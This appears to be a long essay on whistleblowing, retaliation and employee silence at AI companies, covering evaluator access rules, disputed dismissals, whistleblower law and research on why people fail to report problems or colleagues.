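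Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the arrangement.

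The confirmation rule is reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken or may know only part of the story. But staff could easily miss that the rule about first contact keeps Apollo from being a confidential reporting channel. If the engineer who found the skipped test worked at OpenAI, wasn't on the approved list and wrote to Apollo about it, Apollo would have to bring in the company before discussing it with her properly.

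### Three other departures

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had received a formal warning for sharing a memo with board members, in which he warned that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said the alleged leak was a separate planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive.

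According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. If so, the company had two reasons for dismissing him, an ordinary confidentiality rule and his report to its own board. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

Like Balesni, Aschenbrenner decided for himself which details were sensitive. He may have judged well, but the company apparently disagreed, and he found out only after sending the document.

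In January 2026, OpenAI fired a product policy executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company's stated reason didn't involve confidential information, so a clearer rule about leaks wouldn't have protected her. Her case depends on what happened between the two colleagues, which an investigator could at least try to establish by interviewing them and others who were there.

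Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and then spoke publicly. He left by choice, so there is no dismissal to explain. Resigning first is a fairly clean way to separate criticism from a position of trust. It is also a large sacrifice, and a person who resigns can no longer see what the company does next. If every worried employee resigned, the company would lose the people most likely to notice the next problem.

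### Why outsiders usually can't tell

A dismissal can be both retaliation and legitimate enforcement of confidentiality rules. For example, a manager who is tired of a researcher's objections might ask security to search the researcher's messages, and security might find that he did send a confidential file to an evaluator. If the company fires him, it can truthfully cite the file, even though nobody would have looked for it if he had kept quiet.

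The best evidence of whether an employee was fired for his criticism would be how the company treated other people who had sent similar files but hadn't objected to anything. If it only warned them, his criticism probably made the difference. But those records are in personnel files, which outsiders never see. Outsiders usually can't see the file he sent either, so they can't judge whether it contained a dangerous secret or something harmless, like a meeting agenda.

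The public evidence about the October dismissals is mixed. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which became the basis of a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees, according to Korbak and colleagues. Holding such views can't have been enough to get someone fired. But a company that wanted to discourage dissent would do better to fire a few prominent dissenters than hundreds of people.

Vague rules make the problem worse. If a rule is so broad that most people who work with evaluators break it at some point, the company can nearly always find a real violation by someone it wants to remove. The violation is then very weak evidence of the company's motive.

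### How a court would approach it

American courts handle mixed motives by moving the burden of proof between the two sides. Under the older method, set by the Supreme Court in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an employee first offers evidence that he did something the law protects, that the employer punished him, and that the two seem connected. The employer must then state a legitimate reason. The employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext, which is hard if he did break a rule, because the employer's reason is at least partly true.

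Many whistleblower laws, including California's general statute, now use a standard like the one in SB 53. This standard works better when an employer had mixed motives, because the report need only have contributed to the decision.

*Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) shows why the choice of method matters. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, reported that his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong shades so that the company wouldn't have to buy it back from a retailer. He was also missing his sales targets, and PPG fired him. A federal trial court used the older method, which required Lawson to show that his poor sales were a pretext, and ruled for PPG because he couldn't. California's Supreme Court then held that the state's whistleblower statute doesn't require employees to prove pretext. An employee with a bad record can still win if his report helped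 to cause his dismissal, unless the employer proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him for that record anyway.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court took a similar view of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports of fraud at public companies. It held that an employee doesn't have to prove that his employer acted out of hostility. The employer's defence depends on whether the employee, with the same record, would have kept his job if he hadn't made the report.

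Timing is useful evidence of retaliation, but people often read too much into it. A dismissal days after a report suggests a connection, but one two years later suggests very little. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, including reports of suspected lawbreaking, although the employer can rebut this. Timing can also help the employer. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a school district was considering transferring an employee before it learned of her lawsuit, and the Supreme Court held that going ahead with the transfer was not evidence of retaliation. Otherwise, employees who expected to be dismissed could protect their jobs by filing a complaint.

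For the October dismissals, it would therefore help to know when OpenAI opened its investigation and what the three had reported by then. A lawsuit could force the company to produce records of both, unless the parties settled first or had agreed to private arbitration.

A more basic obstacle is that neither of California's main statutes lists outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. Even if Korbak proved that OpenAI fired him for what he told METR, he could still lose a retaliation claim. His claim would be stronger with evidence that he had reported a violation of law or a catastrophic danger to someone senior inside OpenAI, and that this report contributed to the decision to fire him. The same applies to Balesni's conversations with board members, if they included such a report.

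### The danger of letting each person decide

The case for strict control over disclosure is stronger than many supporters of whistleblowing admit. An employee sees only part of the situation and can't take back a secret once it is out. The risk of a mistaken disclosure also grows with the number of people who could make one. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the group's behaviour depends on whoever is most convinced that acting is a good idea, and that person has often made the biggest mistake.

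Suppose 200 people have access to a document that would do harm if it became public, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the public needs to see it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 keep it secret is 0.99^200, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance that somebody releases it. Real colleagues talk to each other, so their mistakes aren't independent, but the risk still grows with the size of the group.

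The article about Astra may be an example. Whoever spoke to The Information perhaps meant to warn the public about a model that was harder to monitor. Yet Korbak and colleagues complain that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They don't explain how, but a report that a leading company has a valuable new technique could well make its competitors want it too.

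Leaks can also damage the arrangements that let outsiders examine a company. An evaluator that works with competing developers needs each one to trust that its secrets won't reach the others. If a company's staff give the evaluator whatever they think it should know, the company may invite fewer evaluators.

These are good arguments for having rules, but they don't justify vague ones. A vague rule has the most effect on people who are trying to obey it. A careful researcher who isn't sure whether she can answer METR's question will give a shorter answer or none. Someone who has already decided to send documents to a journalist knows he is breaking the rule, so uncertainty about its limits won't deter him. Researchers who deal with evaluators every day, many of whom work on safety, also have far more chances to cross an unclear line than colleagues who never talk to outsiders.

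Staying silent can also harm people. The calculation about the 200 employees assumes that disclosure would be a mistake. If the document shows that a model is about to hurt people, and management has ignored every internal warning, it is good that any one of the 200 can act. Deferring to the majority is also not always wise when the whole group holds equity in the company. The practical answer is probably to let an employee get a second opinion from someone with no stake in the launch.

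### What a usable boundary would specify

A usable rule would let a researcher know before she sends a message whether she is allowed to. For a joint investigation with METR, it might look like this invented example:

> Members of the incident team may give METR's listed investigators timelines, test logs and their own opinions about what went wrong. They may not share model weights, working attack prompts or plans for unreleased models. Questions about anything else go to the disclosure officer, who will reply in writing within one working day.

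The rule refers to a list of people because a term like "METR" or "our safety partners" is too loose. An organisation's staff may include someone who has never signed a confidentiality agreement with the company, or who is advising a competitor. A list also means the company can't later treat a conversation with someone on it as suspicious in itself.

Rules on what staff may share have to cover opinions as well as documents. Staff can usually guess that they may not share model weights. They are much less likely to know whether they may tell an evaluator that they disagree with the company's account of an incident, and evaluators need to hear about such disagreements.

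No list will cover everything, particularly during a new kind of incident, so an officer needs the authority to clear disclosures quickly. The officer shouldn't report to the team under investigation and should keep a record of each request and answer. Balesni says he checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details himself. Written approval from an officer would have protected him far better than his own editing, and a written refusal would have protected OpenAI.

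The rule also has to cover what happens when the officer doesn't answer. Treating silence as a refusal would let the company block a disclosure by ignoring the request, while treating it as approval could let out something dangerous because the officer was busy. An unanswered request should probably go to a member of the board's safety committee after a day, and staff should probably be able to appeal a refusal to the same person.

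The disclosure officer can have no say over an employee's reports to a regulator or conversations with their own lawyer. A company that required permission for those would repeat the mistake for which the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KBR. The rule should state this exception plainly, because a junior employee who has just read about the officer will probably assume they need the officer's approval for everything.

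Clear rules can still be bad, so a company has to decide how much openness it wants as well as write its rules down. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and the company's list of approved employees partly does this. But they also wanted "high-trust, high-bandwidth" contact, which any list restricts. Huo reports that when the November terms appeared, Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back.

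None of this would have helped Wang much, because her case was about access, not disclosure. She needed a rule that an employee who reports unwanted access and asks IT to remove it has met her obligation. If OpenAI has evidence that she did more than open one message by accident, that rule wouldn't excuse it.

A company that dismisses someone for mishandling information should give that person its reasons in writing, including the rule they broke and roughly what they did, though it can leave out the secret. Minnesota already requires employers to give a truthful written reason to a dismissed employee who asks for one by the deadline, and bars the employee from suing for defamation over that statement. California has no general rule like it, but a company could adopt one voluntarily.

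If a company gives its reason in writing, it can't easily switch to a better one after a lawyer calls, and the former employee can decide whether to show the document to anyone. Korbak, who says he was told his reason in a meeting, can offer only his own account of it. A written reason wouldn't prove that the company was right, though. The product policy executive knows what OpenAI accused her of and still says the accusation is false.

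## Why do people who notice a problem stay silent?

The October dismissals gave OpenAI's remaining staff a new reason to stay silent. People also stay silent at companies that have never fired anyone for speaking up, and fear of punishment isn't the reason they give most often.

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting and finance, and 85% remembered at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, which 30% mentioned, was fear that others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer. They also mentioned fear of damaging a working relationship (27.5%), the belief that speaking up would achieve nothing (25%), fear of punishment such as losing a job or promotion (22.5%), and fear of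 getting somebody else into trouble (20%).

Forty people is a small sample, and people don't always know why they did something. But the list is useful because the reasons need different remedies. For example, a law against retaliation doesn't help an employee who stays silent because she expects her boss to thank her and then ignore the problem.

People also say less than they mean. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) studied a global consulting firm where staff filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on which ratings count as favourable, an employee gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantive concern. Even then, employees tended to soften the concern or avoid discussing who was responsible. The engineer could do the same by telling her manager that the test logs "look a bit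 thin". She would feel she had reported the skipped test, but he might not realise it.

### Fear of punishment

Fear of punishment is often reasonable. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed about 42,000 of them for *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). Among those who believed that others had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing, about a third perceived threats or acts of reprisal. Some may have wrongly blamed the report for a setback, but a one-in-three chance of reprisal would still put most people off.

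AI staff seem to expect retaliation that is less obvious than dismissal. One insider told AIWI to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Courts have the most trouble recognising these subtle consequences. Others suspected that the channel might be a trap. According to at least one former insider, managers were automatically told which of their staff had taken part in training on the internal whistleblowing process.

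Tools for tracing leaks can add to the fear. In one of the anonymous cases AIWI collected, from February 2026, OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and work out who had had access to the information. A company is entitled to look for leaks, but an engineer who has discussed the skipped test on Slack can't know whether a similar search would turn up her name.

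Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He thought the testing programme was too small and the safety measures ineffective, and after consulting friends he took his concerns to the company's board. By his account, OpenAI then dismissed him from the programme. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI reports that he is still unemployed. These two cases don't show how often reporting a problem harms the person who reports it, but colleagues remember them and rarely hear about the reports that went smoothly.

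### The belief that nothing will change

In the Merit Systems Protection Board's survey, federal employees rated whether the agency would act on a report of wrongdoing as more important to their decision to report than any unpleasant consequence for themselves. The chance of saving lives mattered most. People probably flatter themselves in such surveys, since it sounds better to worry about results than about one's career. But in interviews about real events, Milliken and colleagues also found that people cited futility slightly more often than fear of punishment as a reason for staying silent.

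According to Labenz's summary of AIWI's survey of AI insiders, every respondent doubted that regulators would understand their concerns or be able to act on them. This doubt is separate from the fear of reporting. An anonymous hotline makes reporting safer, but employees who expect nobody to act still have little reason to use it.

AIWI's own cases are more hopeful. It followed six named insiders from AI and large technology companies, all of whom tried internal channels first, and found that each case led to some change at the company. The changes could be modest. After Shane Jones raised concerns about violent and sexualised output from Microsoft's image generator, the company updated some safety features but kept the product on the market. These six cases are evidence that speaking up can work, but not of how often it does, because AIWI chose its 22 named and anonymous cases from more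 than 70, and insiders who were ignored are less likely to have well-documented stories.

### Loyalty

An employee who expects no punishment and a good result may still feel that reporting would be a betrayal. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff*, Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young (2013) treated the decision as a conflict between fairness and loyalty, both of which most people value. They asked 74 people to describe a time when they had reported unethical behaviour, and 61 others to describe a time when they had seen it and kept quiet. The people who had reported used ten times as many words about fairness and justice as those who had kept quiet, and half as many about loyalty.

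These stories could be justifications that people made up afterwards, so the researchers also ran experiments. They asked people to write a short essay in praise of either fairness or loyalty. Those who wrote about fairness were then more willing to report wrongdoing, including poor work by a fellow online worker, than those who wrote about loyalty. This is decent evidence that loyalty affects the decision itself and isn't just an excuse given later. However, the stakes were tiny, and the effect of writing an essay may not last long.

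Loyal staff at an AI company may also stay silent because they think speaking publicly would do harm. Many researchers joined a particular company because they thought it was more careful than its competitors. If they publicise a skipped test, a less careful competitor may gain, and the world may end up with worse models. This could be true in a given case, but staff at every company can believe it at the same time, and it gives them a reason to stay silent about almost anything. The argument is also much weaker against telling the board than against going to a newspaper.

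### Doubt, and waiting for someone else

An engineer who notices that a test seems to be missing may not be sure that anything is wrong. Perhaps another team ran it, or somebody senior agreed to drop it. She will probably look at how her colleagues are behaving, and they may be looking at her behavior for the same reason.

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke drift into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two of the researchers' assistants, who had been told to ignore it, only one student in ten did. Most of the others stayed silent because they had decided it was steam, smog or something from the air conditioning, not because they were cowardly.

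Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) separated the assumption that someone else will act from the doubt people feel when others look calm. Students talked over an intercom from separate rooms, so they couldn't see each other's reactions. They then heard a recording of another student apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

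More witnesses may not make a report more likely, because each witness is less likely to act. Suppose the five listeners in the largest group had all been real and had decided independently. The chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. With two listeners it is 1 − 0.38², or about 86%. Both are almost the same as for a single witness. Groups whose members can see each other may do worse. When three ordinary students sat together in the smoky room, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, far less often than when a student was alone.

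(The worry about leaks in the previous section, that somebody among 200 people will eventually disclose a secret, assumed that each person's chance of acting stays the same however many others know. For reports, at least, it probably falls.)

These were small experiments with strangers, and real bystanders can do better. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, watched security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present. But a street fight is easy to recognize. A missing entry in a test log is more like the smoke, because each person who sees it can find an innocent explanation, and nobody else looks worried.

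### Thirty people who spoke anyway

Beri and Baker instead studied people who spoke up. They sampled cases from lists from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. They marked facts they couldn't settle as unclear, so many of their results are ranges.

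At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to act partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had some hope of money. Whistleblowers have an incentive to sound noble, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing different people's accounts. The mixture of motives seems believable, and it means a company can't dismiss a report just because the whistleblower dislikes the boss.

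The deterrents resemble those in Milliken's interviews. At least 47% of the whistleblowers faced a loss of social standing, which was slightly more common than fear of retaliation or doubt that anyone would act. The true figures could be far higher, because the sources often didn't cover what had held a person back.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unfair dismissal, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% of them, but improved those of 17% to 30%.

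The retaliation figure is about twice the rate federal employees perceived, probably in part because famous cases tend to be ones that turned into a fight. Beri and Baker also recorded what they could about colleagues who kept quiet, but those records were too sparse to publish, so their sample can't show how people who speak up differ from those who don't.

It also contains few people like the engineer. The average age was 45, and about 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, so roughly five people ranked lower. Executives see more of the evidence, can more easily afford a lawyer, and may be more confident that someone will listen. The best evidence on being the most junior person present comes from hospitals and aircraft.

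### What rank adds

In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone 22 hospital nurses, claim to be a doctor they had never met, and order a dose of an unfamiliar drug. The dose was twice the maximum printed on the label. An observer stopped 21 of the nurses on their way to give it.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) ran a similar study, *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, but used a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The study changed several things at once and took place a decade after the first, so it can't show which difference mattered. But it suggests that people defer to superiors largely because they doubt their own judgment. A nurse who knows the drug, or can ask a colleague about it, has less need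 to assume that the doctor is right.

A senior person's manner can also affect whether junior people speak up. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to a senior surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking up. The surgeon then made a mistake during a simulated operation, and 82% of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students.

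Encouraging the students to speak up had a very large effect for so little effort. The effect would probably be smaller in a real operating theatre, because a surgeon who invites questions in the morning may snap at someone by the afternoon, and staff, unlike the students, have jobs to lose. Nearly one in five of the encouraged students still said nothing.

Junior pilots sometimes stay silent too, even though their own lives are at risk. In a 1971 simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated while landing. About a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground because the co-pilot didn't take over in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board later reviewed 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, somebody had failed to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. The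 captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally share the flying fairly evenly. Captains may have kept the harder landings for themselves, which would explain some of the difference. But first officers are also less ready to correct a captain's flying than captains are to correct theirs.

Airlines responded by training crews to question each other, but crew members still sometimes stay silent. Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline. They had spoken up in only about half of the situations they recalled where safety seemed to require it.

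### Does training help?

Trials of training doctors to challenge their superiors have had mixed results. In *Challenging Authority During an Emergency* (2017), Zeev Friedman and colleagues randomly assigned 50 second-year residents to a lesson on challenging a superior or a lesson on general crisis management. Two weeks later, each resident faced a simulated emergency in which a senior doctor made clearly wrong decisions about a patient who couldn't breathe. Raters who didn't know which lesson each resident had received scored the challenges on a six-point scale. The median score was 5 for residents who had learned to challenge a superior and 3.5 for the rest.

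In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Daniel Raemer and colleagues randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a short workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who had already taken it were no more likely to speak up than those who hadn't. The participants were qualified specialists, so inexperience can't explain their silence. Afterwards they gave reasons for holding back, including uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience, and the repercussions they expected.

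The lesson may have worked for Friedman's residents because they were younger and it targeted one particular skill. Neither trial measured behaviour with real patients months later. A workshop can teach a junior employee what to say, but it doesn't change how her boss will react. Based on the surgeon experiment, a company with time for only one afternoon of training should probably train the bosses.

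### What carries over to AI companies

The engineer has days to act, instead of the seconds a trainee has in an operating theatre. She can use that time to reread the policy, check the log again and ask a friend on another team, which is roughly what Rank and Jacobson allowed their nurses to do. But she can also put the decision off until the model has shipped.

A junior employee may also know something that her boss doesn't. In the medical experiments, the senior doctor could see the patient as well as the trainee could, so the trainee had to tell an expert that he was wrong. At an AI company, the junior employee who ran the tests, or found that nobody had run them, may be the only person who has opened the logs. She would often be reporting new information rather than challenging her boss's judgment, which ought to be easier. But if she stays silent, nobody else is likely to catch the problem.

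People who notice a problem may stay silent because they could lose unvested shares if they were dismissed for reporting it. On a common schedule, no shares vest until the first anniversary, so an engineer dismissed after eight months would leave with none, though some AI companies have dropped this waiting period. Work visas and confidentiality agreements also discourage people from speaking up.

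Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an employee who falls out with one has few others to apply to, whereas a surgical trainee who falls out with a hospital can apply to hundreds. Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit and expect whistleblowers to face serious social consequences. They also mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that famous researchers needn't worry much about finding another job. Junior staff lack that protection, and may need a reference from the person they would be reporting.

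Trust in those famous researchers is harder to weigh. Deferring to someone with a long record of being right is usually sensible, and an engineer who challenged every decision would be wrong most of the time. But a brilliant researcher is no better placed than anyone else to know whether somebody ran a particular test. People who respect his judgment can easily end up also trusting him on facts that anyone could check.

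### What AI staff say about their own silence

There is little direct evidence from AI companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a US government-commissioned report whose co-author said the level of concern among staff was hard to overstate. So at least some staff had worries that they would share with an outsider, but this doesn't show what they had told their managers.

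AIWI's interviews and survey of insiders come closer. In the survey results that Labenz summarised, more than 90% couldn't name a single organisation that supports whistleblowers. The direction of these findings is plausible, but neither AIWI's account nor Labenz's summary says how many people responded. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The finding that insiders can't name a support group is also a reason to fund one, and AIWI campaigns on the issue and has received a donation from Labenz.

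AIWI has since designed a better survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey covers barriers to speaking up, takes 5 to 15 minutes, and is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It includes questions about industry details that only insiders should know, to keep out impostors. A nervous insider might notice a slight inconsistency in its privacy promises, since AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also plans to monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published one as of early December 2026.

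Nobody seems to have measured how rank affects silence inside AI companies. In *“Prestige Tax”*, James-Hartree (2026) asked interns and junior researchers at AI safety organisations to fill in a four-minute survey about it in April. James-Hartree assumes in the post that rank is the strongest predictor of silence. That is a reasonable guess to test, but it might influence who responds and how they answer.

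Executives may not be much help in filling the gap. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reported on a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI, in which 90% of the executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about it. Most of these companies don't build AI, but such confidence is probably common in large organisations, because bosses seldom hear about the concerns that people decide not to raise.

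*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited the loss of equity. The 82% figure is one of the least reliable about AI workers.

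The marketing agency Movchan ran the survey. Mousicos gives the percentages without a sample size, and it isn't clear how the agency found its respondents or how many of them work at a frontier developer. The question also combined concerns about safety, capability and accuracy, so someone who once said nothing about an inflated benchmark score would count towards the 82%. In the same survey, 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities. AI workers in general may be that worried, or the survey may have attracted the ones who are.

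Even if the 82% is accurate, it doesn't show that staff at AI companies are unusually likely to stay silent, because Milliken and colleagues got 85% from ordinary office workers in 2003, using a slightly different question. The answers about blacklists and equity would be more useful to a company, because they point to fears that those office workers mostly didn't have, but they need to be confirmed in a survey with a known sample.

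## What makes people willing to report a colleague?

One in five of the office workers Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet for fear of getting somebody else into trouble. For the engineer who saw her teammate copying folders, that fear is probably the main obstacle. He has no power over her, and the company is unlikely to punish her for reporting him. But she may be wrong about him, and she can guess what happens to people who are reported to the security team.

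One answer is that companies should make extra support for the colleague the usual result of a report, and treat catching a thief as a rare side effect. The argument is that dangerous staff are hard to spot in advance. Companies seldom publicise insider incidents, so the data on who causes them are skewed. Traits that go with deliberate harm, such as narcissism and emotional coldness, are easy to hide in a job interview. Software can log what someone downloads but not why. Co-workers see when someone starts drinking, falls behind or stops talking to people, so they should notice trouble first, but they keep it to themselves because reporting feels like betraying a friend. If reports usually led to support, staff would report more, and earlier, while a problem with money or a marriage was still fixable.

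Careless insiders seem to cause more incidents than malicious ones, which favours help and training over punishment. There is less evidence that support reduces insider risk. A Carnegie Mellon report, *Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threat*, based that claim on three incidents and a survey. Researchers for the US military have studied for decades whether co-workers notice problems first and why they don't report them.

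### What cleared staff would and wouldn't report

The Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) studies how the US Department of Defense decides whom to trust with secrets. The department expects staff with security clearances to report colleagues' worrying behaviour in 13 categories, including security violations, drinking, debt and sexual behaviour. In *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) investigated why staff seldom did so. They interviewed 45 managers at 20 federal agencies and ran six focus groups with a total of 20 supervisors and 19 co-workers.

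They also drew on a review of 4,721 files from the routine checks that people with clearances undergo every few years. Interviews with co-workers produced relevant information in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the agency. Interviews with ex-spouses were rare but produced relevant information in 16% to 29% of cases. This is some evidence against the idea that co-workers notice first, but it doesn't refute it, because ex-spouses have more reason to be harsh and the co-workers may have known things they didn't tell.

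Participants in the focus groups were ready to report acts with an obvious link to security or safety, such as stealing secret material or pulling a knife on someone in the car park. They mostly wouldn't report drinking, marital trouble or mental illness. One supervisor guessed that 100 such cases went unreported for every one that was reported. A co-worker described a man who reeked of alcohol in the lift. Everyone knew, and managers had already disciplined him, but he was still drinking.

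Participants gave several reasons besides loyalty for not reporting colleagues. They couldn't see what a colleague's divorce had to do with espionage. They expected anyone they reported to lose their clearance and therefore their job ("With Security, it's the death penalty!", one supervisor joked), so supervisors preferred to go to human resources, which had milder options. Participants also didn't know what the security office did with reports and never heard how a case ended. Some feared that colleagues would find out who had made the report.

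The seriousness of the act matters a great deal. In a 1992 survey of federal employees that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, 35% of those who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit reported it, compared with 53% of those who had seen theft of government money and 78% of those who had seen bribery. (Only 23 people had seen bribery, so the last figure is rough.)

Theodore Sarbin and Robert Giacalone reviewed the research for PERSEREC and disagreed about what to do. Sarbin argued that a rule requiring people to report their peers' personal problems would fail, because people learn from childhood not to inform on their peers. Giacalone also expected little reporting, but thought that clearer rules and training could raise it slightly. Drawing on both, Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list of serious behaviours that staff must report, and wanted supervisors to refer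 people with personal problems to counselling or treatment. PERSEREC later drew up such a list, and everything on it requires "little or no speculation", according to *Personnel Security*, a resource page from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

This research supports making help the usual response to a colleague's personal problems, but it counts against sending every worry to the same office. The supervisors were already willing to help someone who drank, but they avoided the security office because they would lose control of what happened next. A company that wants to hear about distress should probably let employees report it somewhere other than the security office.

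Even a short list leaves room for innocent explanations. In two American espionage cases, colleagues interpreted similar acts very differently. A co-worker of Jonathan Pollard, a naval intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, saw him carry a package of top-secret material to a car late on a Friday and reported it. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a member of a Navy spy ring, saw classified papers in his personal locker and knew he took others home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and none of them reported him before his arrest.

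Wood and Marshall-Mies also quote Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, who said from prison that he wished somebody had told his supervisor he was struggling. That may be true, but a convicted spy has an obvious reason to think others could have stopped him.

### Silence without loyalty

People also fail to report strangers, so loyalty to colleagues can't explain all of the silence. In 2020 psychologists at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, posed as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. They sent three increasingly blatant LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company near Washington. According to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, no more than 39% of the employees reported the messages, even though reporting them would have betrayed nobody. Some of those who didn't presumably treated them as ordinary unwanted mail from a recruiter.

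Officials often fail to pass on what they know, too. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) checked whether serious events recorded in other government databases also appeared in the system that tracks security clearances. Between 65% and 99% had no matching entry, depending on the kind of event and how strict the matching was. For positive drug tests the figure was 91% to 98%, even though a laboratory had already recorded each test and no co-worker needed to inform on anyone. Some entries may have existed under another heading or outside the time window. Still, a company could persuade many more staff to speak and gain little if the people who receive their reports don't pass them on.

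Employees of private companies can be similarly reluctant. For *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 16 financial services organisations about reporting a co-worker's worrying behaviour. Some said both that they would report and that they wouldn't. The researchers concluded that employees want to report, "but not at their own expense".

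Confidentiality may make people more willing to report a colleague. NIST, the US standards agency, published findings from interviews with 13 organisations, in which companies said that a confidential programme had increased reports of suspicious incidents. This was the companies' own impression, and the additional reports weren't necessarily useful.

### People who knew about planned violence

People often stay silent even about a planned killing, so thinking the harm is minor can't be their only reason for silence. In 2002, the US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 school attacks and found that in 81% of them, at least one other person had known something about the plan. Nearly all of these people were friends, schoolmates or siblings.

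*Prior Knowledge of Potential School-Based Violence* (Pollack and Modzeleski, 2008) reports interviews with a small number of students who had known about a planned attack. Some stayed silent because they didn't believe it would happen or thought they had more time. The atmosphere at school also mattered, and some said nothing because they expected adults to treat them as suspects. This is some of the best support for the idea that people report more when they trust the response, although it comes from a few teenagers' recollections of a terrible event.

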